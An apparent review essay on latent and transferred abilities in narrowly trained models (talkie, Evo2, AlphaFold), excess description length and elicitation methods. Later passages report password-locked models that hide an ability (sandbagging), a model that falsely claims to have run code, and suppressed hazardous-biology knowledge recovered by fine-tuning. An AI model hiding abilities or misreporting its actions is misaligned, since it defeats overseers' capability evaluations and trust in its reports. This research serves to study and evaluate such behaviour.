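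Levine and colleagues think the solution suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Old books could have taught the idea, since schoolbooks explained that subtraction undoes addition and Caesar's shift cipher was famous long before computers. But the encoder's line contains only three plus or minus signs, so a model that copied it and flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time. With 100 attempts, even a model that rarely flipped a sign would probably produce the answer. A better test would compare how likely the model is to write a minus sign at that point when the description is for a decoder and when it is for another encoder. If talkie connects decoding with subtraction, the minus sign should be much more likely for the decoder.

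Even if talkie understands inverses, it is similar to Liu and Bedny's students, who could follow a procedure before they knew Python. The students then had to learn the notation, whereas talkie could copy nearly all of it from the prompt.

The twin outperformed talkie in Python partly because it had seen code and partly because it had learned from cleaner text. Software transcribed talkie's books and newspapers from scanned pages and made many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Still, talkie performed similarly to its twin on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, so bad transcription is unlikely to explain most of the gap in Python.

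The text that leaked past the filters also taught talkie some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues tested its conversational version on 1,025 events from after 1930 and 719 earlier ones. It gave correct details for 0.9% of the later events, but never with the right year. It gave correct details for 53.3% of the earlier events, and got both the details and the year right for 34.5%. Leaked text therefore seems to be a small part of what it learned.

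Luo and colleagues traced one leak in their own model, knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, to a series of publications that began before their cutoff and continued long after it. Their filter had dated the whole series by its starting date. A long-running mathematics journal could bring computer programs into a historical collection in the same way. Leaked code isn't needed to explain talkie's successes, because they required so little beyond what was in the prompt, but it would be a serious concern if talkie wrote long programs.

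### The same model after training on software repairs

Talkie has since been trained extensively on Python. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm reports fine-tuning it on 100,000 step-by-step records of software engineering tasks. Over five runs on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that involves fixing real problems in existing software, the fine-tuned model solved an average of 20 (4.48%). The web-trained twin, fine-tuned the same way, averaged 5.75% over three runs, according to *talkie-web-coder*. Its lead depends heavily on one run, in which it solved 31 problems. It solved 23 in each of the other two, and the 1930 model also solved 23 in two of its runs.

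Both scores are so low that there is little room for a gap between them, so their closeness is only weak evidence that seeing code in pretraining hardly matters once a model gets enough practice. *mini coder 1.7b* reports 18.6% for a modern model with 1.7 billion weights and 26.8% for one with 4 billion, each fine-tuned on 400,000 similar records. Those models had four times as much practice, but they are much smaller than talkie. The twin was probably a poor starting point for programming, so nearly matching it isn't impressive.

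The scores are also weak evidence of what talkie could do beforehand. *mini-coder* puts the 400,000 records at about 5.5 billion tokens, so talkie's 100,000 probably contained more than a billion. That may be enough to teach a network a good deal of Python from scratch. Somebody would have to train a network with random weights on the same records to measure what the old books contributed.

### Hidden rules written in DNA letters

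A prompt can hold far fewer than a billion tokens, so tests of in-context learning show more clearly what the model itself contributes. Developers had trained some earlier DNA models on demonstrations to teach them to learn from examples, but Evo2 had only learned to predict the next letter of DNA.

Breslow and colleagues tested it with 100 rules that each turn one string of eight binary digits into another. Thirty are simple operations, such as reversing the string, flipping every digit, or filling the string with whichever digit is more common. The other 70 apply two operations in a row.

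In each trial, the researchers chose one DNA letter at random to stand for 0, another for 1, and a third to separate the examples. If these letters are A, C and G, and the rule is to flip every digit, the example 01011100 → 10100011 becomes ACACCCAACACAAACCG. Nothing marks where the input stops and the output begins, so the model also has to work that out. The researchers gave the same problems to Qwen3, a family of language models, with randomly chosen digits in place of the letters, so a 0 might appear as 7 and a 1 as 3.

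Each model had eight trials per rule, and an answer counted as correct only if all eight digits were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors of about three points.

| Examples in the prompt | Evo2, 7 billion weights | Evo2, 40 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| 16 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 22.9 |
| 32 | 29.8 | 28.9 | 25.5 |
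| 64 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 32.6 |
| 128 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 33.8 |

A model could be right fairly often without learning any rule, just by repeating the most common output in the prompt, because about a quarter of the correct outputs are all 0s or all 1s. But this strategy doesn't improve with more examples, and the largest Evo2 gained almost four points on average each time the number of examples doubled. It was significantly better than the baseline from 16 examples onwards, and the 7-billion-weight version was from 32.

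There is another shortcut that does improve with more examples. With 128 of them, the prompt contains half of the 256 possible inputs, though never the one in the question. Whether a model can look up the answer depends on how many digits of the input matter, which Breslow and colleagues call the rule's BitLoad:

$$\text{BitLoad}(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{some } x \text{ has } f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right].$$

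Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with digit $i$ flipped, and the bracket is 1 if flipping that digit changes the output for at least one string. A rule that always gives the same output has a BitLoad of 0, filling the string with its last digit has 1, and reversing the string has 8. If only four digits matter, at least 15 other inputs have the same output as the one in the question, and the prompt almost certainly includes one of them.

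Evo2's accuracy was nearly perfect at a BitLoad of 0, above 40% at 4 and about 20% at 8. Nineteen of the 100 rules have a BitLoad of 0 or 1, so these easiest rules could account for almost half of Evo2's 41% overall accuracy.

Copying an output from the prompt can't work for the identity rule, which repeats the input, or for the rule that flips every digit. Both rules give each input a different output, so the correct answer for a new input has never appeared as an output in the prompt. The largest Evo2 model got five out of eight right on each rule, which can't be luck with 256 possible answers. Eight trials are enough to show that a DNA model can apply some rules to new strings.

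An induction circuit learned from repeated stretches of DNA could explain Evo2's success with the identity rule, but flipping every digit is harder to explain this way. In about a third of trials, the two random letters would be ones that pair in DNA, A with T or C with G, so flipping would resemble matching one strand to the other. Comparing accuracy across letter pairs would show whether those trials were easier.

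An untrained Evo2 would be a weak control because it would rarely produce a valid answer. Training the same architecture on shuffled DNA would better show whether the model's ability to learn from examples comes from the structure of DNA. The architecture could also contribute to this ability, since Evo2 combines attention with convolutional layers, unlike an ordinary transformer.

### Shifts, counting and frameshifts

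Evo2 and Qwen3 did well on different rules. With 128 examples, the largest Evo2 model led on rules that transform many digits at once. One such rule flips every digit and then replaces the first four with zeros, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. Evo2 got this right in seven of eight trials, and Qwen3 in two. Qwen3 did better on simple shifts and on some rules that involve counting, such as filling the string with the rarer digit. Another rule fills the string with its last digit, then moves everything one place to the right and puts a zero in front. Qwen3 got this right in all eight trials, and Evo2 in four.

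Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo2's weakness with shifts comes from its training data. Cells read the protein-coding parts of DNA three letters at a time, so inserting or deleting one letter changes every group of three after it. These changes, called frameshifts, often ruin the protein, and natural selection removes most of them. A DNA model's training data would therefore rarely contain a gene next to a copy shifted by one letter. Other researchers had found that deleting or shifting a single letter raises Evo2's uncertainty about what follows much more than other common mutations do.

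If this is right, Evo2 has carried over a bias from its old domain, much as people who read graphs seem to carry one over from judging the tilt of objects. But the detailed results don't fit this explanation very well. The rule on which Evo2 got four out of eight hardly requires shifting, because the output is always a zero followed by seven copies of one digit. Evo2 also beat Qwen3, by three correct answers to none, on a rule that moves every digit one place to the left, puts the first at the end, and flips them all. That shift should have been just as unnatural for a DNA model.

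Eight trials are also too few to compare individual rules. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would get all eight right about 10% of the time, and four or fewer right about 11% of the time. Researchers who search 100 rules for the biggest differences between two models will find some large gaps that are due only to chance. Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of trials makes comparisons of individual tasks much less reliable. The frameshift explanation is worth testing, but these results give it little support.

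### How the encoding changes the score

Qwen3 can copy strings, but an unfamiliar encoding hid this ability in the experiment. After 128 examples of a string followed by an exact copy, the 14-billion-weight model copied a new string in only one of eight trials. Yet Qwen3's base models easily learn the identity rule when arrows and line breaks separate the inputs from the outputs. Qwen3 also did much better with real 0s and 1s instead of random digits, presumably because it had seen many binary strings in training.

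For this reason, Breslow and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that Evo2 can learn in context, but not that it is better at this than Qwen3. All of Evo2's training consisted of long sequences of a few repeated letters, so a prompt made from three symbols was much closer to its training data than to Qwen3's. Evo2's failures may also depend on the encoding. If a language model can fail to copy a string because arrows are missing from the prompt, Evo2's poor counting scores might improve if the problems were written differently.

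Historical language models show the same effect with ordinary English. Luo and colleagues started with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. They kept questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in the style and setting of an earlier period. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

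| Model | Modern wording | Old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Luo and colleagues' 1913 model | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |

Qwen3 led talkie by 15 points with modern wording and by less than two with old-fashioned wording. The rewritten test used fewer questions, so the scores are not perfectly comparable. But a change in difficulty would probably have moved all the models' scores in the same direction, whereas the modern models got worse and two of the three historical ones clearly improved.

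The format of a question can matter more than its style. Before fine-tuning for conversation, talkie gave the right year and correct details for only 2.9% of the historical events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% afterwards. The base model probably had most of this knowledge already, since the fine-tuning aimed to make it follow instructions and used general material such as etiquette manuals and encyclopedias. It may have continued the text instead of answering. Tests for leaked knowledge can miss some of it for the same reason. The base model revealed details of only 0.3% of later events, a third as many as the conversational version.

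A well-chosen encoding can also turn a model that only predicts letters into a classifier without changing its weights. Breslow and colleagues tested whether Evo2 could identify promoters, the regions where a cell begins to copy a gene, in human DNA. They gave it example sequences, each followed by a label, which was one letter repeated 24 times for promoters and another for everything else. For a new sequence, they checked which label the model gave the higher probability. The 7-billion-weight model was right 48.2% of the time with one example, 63.6% with 16 and a modest 68.6% with 256, where guessing would give 50%. When they shuffled the labels on the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, so the model must have been using the connection between sequences and labels.

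### AlphaFold as a judge of other methods' structures

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins, turned out to have a valuable ability it wasn't designed for. It normally starts with a protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Two positions that tend to mutate together across these sequences are probably in contact, which gives AlphaFold strong clues about the protein's shape.

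Biologists often face a different problem, which is to choose the best of many candidate structures that other methods have proposed. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, found a way to make AlphaFold do this. It has an input for templates, which are known structures of related proteins. They put a candidate structure there instead, hid its amino acids so that AlphaFold would not trust it merely because the sequence matched, and gave no data about related proteins. AlphaFold then produced its own structure and two measures of confidence in it, known as pLDDT and pTM. The researchers scored the candidate as

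$$\text{score}=\text{pLDDT}\times\text{pTM}\times\text{TM},$$

where TM measures how closely AlphaFold's structure matches the candidate, with 1 for a perfect match. The last factor is necessary because AlphaFold may be confident only after changing the candidate a lot. Suppose its confidence measures are 0.9 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it leaves the candidate almost unchanged, with a TM of 0.95, the score is 0.68. If it moves far away, with a TM of 0.5, the score is only 0.36.

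On 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true quality. DeepAccNet, a neural network designed to judge structures, reached 0.831, and the energy formula of Rosetta, a long-established program for modelling proteins, reached 0.760. AlphaFold predicted the structures of these proteins very poorly from sequence alone, with an average TM of 0.408, so the results are probably not explained by its having memorized some of them in training. The scores also beat every competing method on a separate set of proteins from CASP14, a contest for predicting unpublished protein structures.

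Roney and Ovchinnikov's explanation is that AlphaFold learned two separable abilities. One is something like an energy function, which rates how well a sequence fits a shape, and the other is using related proteins to find a promising shape. Without related proteins, AlphaFold can still recognise a good structure but usually can't find one. A later study, *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, used AlphaFold's scores to predict which proteins bind to LC8. It also found evidence of a learned energy function, but concluded that this function probably resembles the natural one only near the most stable shapes. AlphaFold's scores for very bad structures may therefore be uninformative.

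Roney and Ovchinnikov found other uses for AlphaFold's ability to rate how well a structure fits a sequence. They connected two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and the other to rate them, and adjusted the first copy's input until the second gave higher confidence scores. This clearly improved predictions for 50 of 123 proteins when AlphaFold had no data on related proteins. They also searched for sequences that would fold into a given shape. The sequences they found matched the natural ones at 29.1% of positions, about the same as those from methods like Rosetta.

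AlphaFold's new task was still in biology and close to its original training, since its developers had trained it to estimate confidence in its own structures and it now had to judge structures from other sources. This required no new training. Most of the effort went into working out how to pose the task, which took experts who knew about the template input and thought of hiding the amino acids.

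### Which abilities carried over

In all these successes, the input contained the material specific to the new task. Talkie was given a working encoder, Evo2 was given examples of the rule, and AlphaFold was given a finished candidate structure. The models contributed operations such as copying, substituting symbols, and checking whether two things fit together. They did badly when they had to produce specialised content themselves. Talkie couldn't write more than very short programs, and AlphaFold usually couldn't find a structure without related proteins or a good candidate to start from.

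Talkie and its twin performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on factual knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the difference in performance between the models shrank by about half. Here too, the ability to work with language and numbers seems to depend less on when the training text was written than factual knowledge does.

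An operation may not carry over to a new task even when the input contains everything it needs. Evo2 did worse than Qwen3 on two rules like checking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which requires no outside knowledge. Predicting DNA may give a model little practice in counting across a whole sequence, but the evidence is weak because each rule had only eight trials.

People can also overestimate what a narrowly trained model can do within its own domain. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past, in part by having them write in the style of a particular decade. Talkie was only modestly good at this, although its training should have given it a great advantage, and its imitations of nineteenth-century writing tended to sound too modern. Most of its training text probably came from the later decades, and training only on old books did not guarantee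 that it could tell one old decade from another.

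## Telling a latent capability from one that fine-tuning adds

Talkie's scores on software repairs don't show whether fine-tuning brought out something the model had learned from the old books or taught it programming from nothing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe the general problem: a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before fine-tuning, and both can score better after it.

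Whether an ability is latent or absent affects who could get the model to perform it. Someone with a handful of examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, but an absent one requires enough data and computation to teach it.

### A definition that depends on a budget

A definition of latent capability has to include an adaptation budget, such as a maximum number of training examples. Without one, it covers everything that a network could ever learn. For example, if a network with random weights could learn any task from enough data, then French, chess and weather forecasting would all be latent in it, though none of them would be under a limit of 50 examples.

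A test for latent ability needs a control as well as a budget, because a budget alone lets in some odd cases. From 50 examples, the same random network might well learn to answer "yes" whenever a string begins with a 1, but it would be strange to say that it had this ability all along. An ability is latent in a model, at a given budget, if the model fails without adaptation but reaches a stated score within the budget, and a suitable control with the same budget does not reach that score. The control could be an untrained network, or a model whose training left out whatever supposedly produced the ability.

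The number of weights allowed to change also has to be right for a difference to show. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a random fraction of the trainable weights change. For one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an earlier search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for inventing code runs and 0% for the other two behaviours. This difference did not show when too few weights could change, because the model learned nothing, or when all of them could.

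These experiments measured how readily a model does something, not whether it can. Google's Gemma 3 learned to express distress when 5% of the trainable weights could change, but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma 3 can write Greek, but it had no tendency to answer English speakers in it. A test for a capability has to score whether the answers are correct, because a model can adopt an expert's style without the expertise.

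The same fine-tuning budget can give different results for models of different sizes. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on only 29 written-out solutions from the model DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. At a budget of 29 examples, the ability was therefore latent only in the largest model.

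Whether an evaluator finds a latent capability also depends on which methods they are allowed to use. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew that the ability was there. On a coding task, only fine-tuning revealed it without the password. An evaluator who could only write prompts would have concluded that these models couldn't do the task.

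Researchers can also test how few weights they need to train to bring out a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. A hundred 32-bit weights hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is too little space for much skill at mathematics or reading, so the frozen weights must have supplied most of it. The number of trained weights gives only an upper limit on the information the model absorbed, though, and the model might need far less.

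### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Excess description length estimates how much useful information a model takes from its fine-tuning data. The calculation starts with the loss on a single label, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits when the model gives the correct label probability $p$. A model that gives "yes" and "no" a 50% probability each has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives the correct label a 93% probability has a loss of about 0.1 bits.

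This is also the shortest average length of a message that could communicate the label to someone who has a copy of the model. Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical models and agree on exactly how to train them. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first label in a code based on the model's prediction, which uses fewer bits for labels the model gave a higher probability. They each train their copy on that example, then use the updated model for the next label. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

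The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses, each measured before the model trained on that label. Some of this total taught the model nothing of general use. Even the final model can't predict new labels perfectly, so sending $n$ new ones would still cost $n$ times its average loss on test examples. Subtracting that cost leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

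Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on label $y_i$ for input $x_i$, using the weights $\theta_{i-1}$ the model had after the first $i-1$ examples. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average test loss with the final weights.

Suppose we fine-tune two models on the same 100 yes/no labels. Both start at chance, with a loss of 1 bit, and end with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first model's loss stays at 1 bit for five examples and then drops immediately to 0.1 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, averaging 0.55 bits.

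| | Loss drops after five examples | Loss falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the 100 labels (bits) | 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1 = 14.5 | 100 × 0.55 = 55 |
| Cost of 100 new labels (bits) | 10 | 10 |
| Excess description length (bits) | 4.5 | 45 |

The second model absorbed ten times as much information to reach the same score. We would expect this if the first model already had the ability and fine-tuning only had to specify the task, while the second model had to learn how to do it.

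Another clue is how the average information absorbed per example changes with the amount of data. If we had stopped after 10 examples, the first model would already have absorbed its 4.5 bits, or 0.45 per example. The second model's loss would have fallen only to about 0.91, so it would have absorbed about 0.45 bits in total, or 0.045 per example. After 100 examples, the averages are reversed, at about 0.045 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect the average to fall from the start when fine-tuning elicits an ability, and to rise for a while when it teaches one.

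Random labels provide a useful check. If all 100 labels were chosen by coin toss, a sensible model would have a loss of 1 bit on each and a final test loss of 1 bit, so the EDL would be 100 − 100 = 0. Memorising the training labels later wouldn't change this, because it doesn't help the model predict new ones.

A single example can sometimes provide a lot of information. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. If the label is "yes", it provides 10 bits and identifies the rule. But the model gives "yes" a probability of only 1 in 1,024, and a yes/no label can't provide more than 1 bit on average. Mutual information is an average and can never exceed the entropy of either quantity, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be much larger than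 the label's entropy. This mistake doesn't affect the definition of EDL, and an example whose answer is a whole paragraph can easily carry many bits.

### Measurements on language models

Donoway and colleagues' formal paper illustrates these ideas with simplified cases like the one above. Its companion, *Bits That Count*, tests them on language models, using tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from one example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

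The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers put the ability into the model themselves. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication reduced the information needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. The pattern across dataset sizes also changed from the one they expect for teaching to the one they expect for elicitation. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two tasks that happen to differ in difficulty, because the researchers knew what had changed. They also found that the EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels at random.

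Training only a small set of added weights, with the rest frozen, works as well as training the whole model up to a certain number of bits absorbed per added weight, and worse beyond that. In these experiments, the limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight for elicited abilities and more than 1 bit for taught ones. With 10,000 added weights, performance would begin to suffer between 100 and 1,000 bits for an elicited ability, but only above 10,000 bits for a taught one.

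It isn't clear why the limits differ, since the same weights can presumably store the same amount in both cases. Donoway and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of learning differ in how much new structure the weights must encode, but they say the theoretical basis for the limits is an open question. Until someone explains the limits, it would be risky to use these numbers to classify an ability in a very different kind of network, such as a DNA model.

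### What can distort the measurement

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. With a higher learning rate, the steady learner in the example might need only 20 training examples to improve instead of 100, which would greatly reduce the information it appeared to need. Or the higher rate might make the early predictions worse and increase the total. Comparisons between models are fair only if researchers use the same procedure for each model or repeat the test with several procedures. The learning rate reversed the ranking of frozen and fully trained language models, and it could also reverse a ranking by EDL.

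Learning the format of the answers can also look like learning the task. Suppose the model that needed only five examples initially puts most of its probability on "yes" and "no", but the labels are "1" and "0". It gives the correct symbol a probability of one in 1,024, a loss of 10 bits, on each of the first three examples before it adjusts. The total loss on those three labels is then 30 bits instead of 3, which raises the EDL from 4.5 to 31.5. The model now looks much more like the one that had to learn the task, though only its initial answer format is different.

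Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or converting outputs to a standard form. Scoring only the answer would be enough if the model had to learn to begin its output with "The answer is". In the example with "1" and "0", the answer itself is in the unfamiliar format, so the researchers would instead need to compare the probabilities of just the two permitted symbols.

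A low EDL can be misleading in other ways. A model that learns nothing has an EDL of zero, so the number means little unless performance improved. A very simple task also takes little information to learn, even for a network with no relevant ability. The random network that learned to check for an initial 1 would have a low EDL, as would a capable model that only had to learn which task to perform. To tell these cases apart, we need to train a control on the same task and check whether the model needed much less information than the control.

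### Image models that could draw what they wouldn't draw on request

Training brings out the latent abilities discussed so far, but Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found some that needed only a different way of giving the instruction. They trained diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, a combination the models had never seen.

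The models received each request as numbers that specified the colour and size. With ordinary requests, some of the five runs began to draw small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did. The researchers also tried exaggerating the request, for example by asking for a stronger blue than the one in the training data, and adding "blue" and "small" directions to the model's activations. Each method worked from about 6,000 steps in all five runs.

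The same methods did not work earlier in training, so something in the model must have changed at around 6,000 steps, and the researchers were not simply supplying the answer themselves by pushing so hard. To find what was missing between then and 8,000 steps, they took the part that reads the request from a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions of the same model. With this part, versions from about the point where the other methods began to work could respond to ordinary requests. This suggests that the model could already vary colour and size independently at that stage, but hadn't yet learned to connect the request to that ability.

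Ambiguous training data widened the gap. In another experiment with red and blue circles and triangles, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the descriptions of red triangles. The models then tended to treat redness as part of being a triangle. In three of the five runs, the model still couldn't draw blue triangles from ordinary requests after 2,000 steps, although exaggerated requests worked perfectly from about step 1,000.

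In a test with photographs of celebrities, the model never learned to produce women wearing hats from ordinary requests, even after 2 million training steps. When the researchers changed its activations, it produced them from about 500,000 steps onwards. Judged only by ordinary requests, the ability would have seemed absent throughout training, but from then on researchers could elicit it without new training examples if they knew which directions to add to the activations. The Othello model's representation of the board also became easy to use only after researchers found the right directions.

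These models were trained narrowly, so the results are more relevant here than most work on language models. But the hidden ability was to combine a familiar colour with a familiar size, in the kind of picture the models were trained on. The experiments show that a model can have an ability for a long time before ordinary requests reveal it, but not that training on coloured circles produces abilities in other domains.

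### Gene terms that a model half knew

Researchers can look for faint knowledge in a language model by asking it the same question many times. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) did this with the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of terms about what genes do. Each term has an identifier, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". A model can't deduce the number from the word, so if it gives the right identifier for a term that was not in its fine-tuning data, it almost certainly learned the number before fine-tuning.

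Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a broadly trained language model from Meta, on 400 terms with their identifiers. They tested it on 379 other terms that it had got wrong before fine-tuning. Over 20 passes through the training data, the model gave the correct identifier at some point for 22 of the 379 (5.8%).

Before the fine-tuning, the researchers had sampled 50 answers for each term and classified the knowledge as latent if at least one was right. Only about 40 of the 379 terms met this standard, but the gains were concentrated among them. After adjusting for how often terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature, a term with latent knowledge was about 14 times as likely as one without it to become correct at any given time. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 43.

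The model may have had a little latent knowledge of some terms classed as having none. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, there's a 61% chance that 50 samples won't include it. Some of the 22 successes may also have been temporary, because a term counted if the model got it right after any of the 20 passes, and the model's answers fluctuated. Of the 43 terms it had known before fine-tuning, it got 24 wrong at least once, and this happened much more often with terms outside the training set. Fine-tuning may therefore have brought out some identifiers while hiding others.

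Elicitation and teaching also happened in the same training run. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 terms from a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms, and it learned 71.9% of them. It learned 98.4% of the terms it had latent knowledge of and 69.7% of the rest. The first group took about 3 passes on average, compared with 11 for the second. The overall score combines facts the model partly knew with a larger number it apparently learned from scratch.

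### Knowledge removed from the training data

The gene-term study had to infer from samples what the model already knew. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) controlled this much more directly by filtering text about potentially hazardous biology out of the training data. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. These models did much worse than one trained on unfiltered data on questions related to that subject, with no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

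The filtered models still lacked most of the knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo protections that developers add after a model has learned the material.

A comparison of filtered models and models with suppressed knowledge illustrates the difference between absent and latent abilities. The filtered models were trained on data that left out a subject, while the suppressed models had learned the subject and were then trained to disrupt their own processing of related questions. Both kinds did badly on tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned both on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The suppressed models quickly recovered the knowledge, but the filtered models did not improve. Since the articles couldn't have taught the answers, the suppressed models must still have had the knowledge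 in some form.

The evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge covers only the amounts of fine-tuning that the researchers tried. Three hundred million tokens is a lot for fine-tuning but only about 0.05% of the models' earlier training data, and a model can presumably learn the subject from enough text. The result is good evidence that this kind of missing knowledge takes a lot of fine-tuning to restore, but it doesn't show that restoring it is impossible.

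Scores on such tests can also rise for reasons other than knowledge. On the original set of multiple-choice questions, always choosing the longest answer was correct 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question, but scores still often rose when they trained models on documents containing deliberately false biology. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test. Like learning an answer format, this would raise the score without adding the ability the test is supposed to measure.

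The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but left intact the ability to find an answer in a passage and relate it to a question.

### Facts and general procedures

Teaching a model separate facts takes a lot of information because learning one rarely helps with the next. The Gene Ontology has 39,354 terms, so picking out the right identifier for a term takes about 15 bits. Learning the whole catalogue takes more than half a million bits, however the training is designed. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, each identifier would occupy about eight weights, and the full catalogue would need at least a quarter of a million.

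The number of examples needed also grows with the number of facts a task requires. If a task requires 100 unrelated facts and each example contains one of them at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues use this calculation to explain why a model that is learning something new may improve slowly at first and then faster, since it can't do the task well until it has seen most of the facts.

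A procedure can cover any number of cases with one short rule. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small language models on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, in which zero appeared only as the last digit of a larger number. None of the models could then reliably solve problems such as 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The models improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero.

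Models first trained on English text needed only about half as many examples. The researchers had removed digits and mathematical symbols from this text so that the models would not learn arithmetic from it. But they had converted many of the numbers to words, so the text could still have contained "zero", or a sentence saying that two and two make four. The advantage might come from such sentences, from a more general benefit of learning language, or from weights that were easier to train.

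Whether zero was latent in these models depends on the budget of training examples. Suppose a model without language training needs 200 examples and a model with it needs 100. The ability is then latent in only the second model with a budget of 150 examples, in neither with 50, and in both with 300. Even the model without language training needs far fewer examples than it would need to memorise thousands of unrelated identifiers.

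Many useful tasks need both facts and procedures. To repair a program, for example, a model has to follow what the program does and know the names and behaviour of the functions the program uses. Old books could have taught talkie some of the reasoning, but not the function names.

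## Whether findings about brains predict anything about narrow networks

Old books contain reasoning, so talkie could learn to reason from them, and we can say so without knowing anything about brains. In the argument from recycling, however, the way people learn to read and program is a reason to expect general abilities in networks that nobody has tested yet. Premises 1 and 2 (people redirect older circuits, which already did something similar) serve as evidence for premise 3 (networks trained on narrow data also acquire general computations). That works only if brains and narrow networks have some common reason to develop general computations.

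### Why both might develop general computations

Economy is the obvious candidate explanation for circuit reuse. A brain or a network with limited room can do more if one circuit serves many tasks than if every task needs its own. Anderson predicted from this that more tasks should use the brain areas that evolved earlier, because those areas have been available for longer. He treated areas towards the back of the brain as older, which he admits is an oversimplification, and found that areas further forward were active in fewer tasks. The correlation was −0.41, so position accounts for about a sixth of the variation.

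Recordings from animals show reuse at a finer scale. In a study that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in August 2026, mice had to judge whether two tones were the same. A group of neurons in the prefrontal cortex stored the first tone while the mice waited for the second, and after the second tone the same group stored the action the mouse was about to take. The researchers have not yet silenced these neurons to test whether the mice need them. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in monkeys that switched between three related tasks.

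The best evidence from artificial networks comes from Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained small recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another, on 15 tasks at once. In one task, the network receives a direction, holds it in memory during a delay, and then responds in the same direction. In another, it must respond in the opposite direction.

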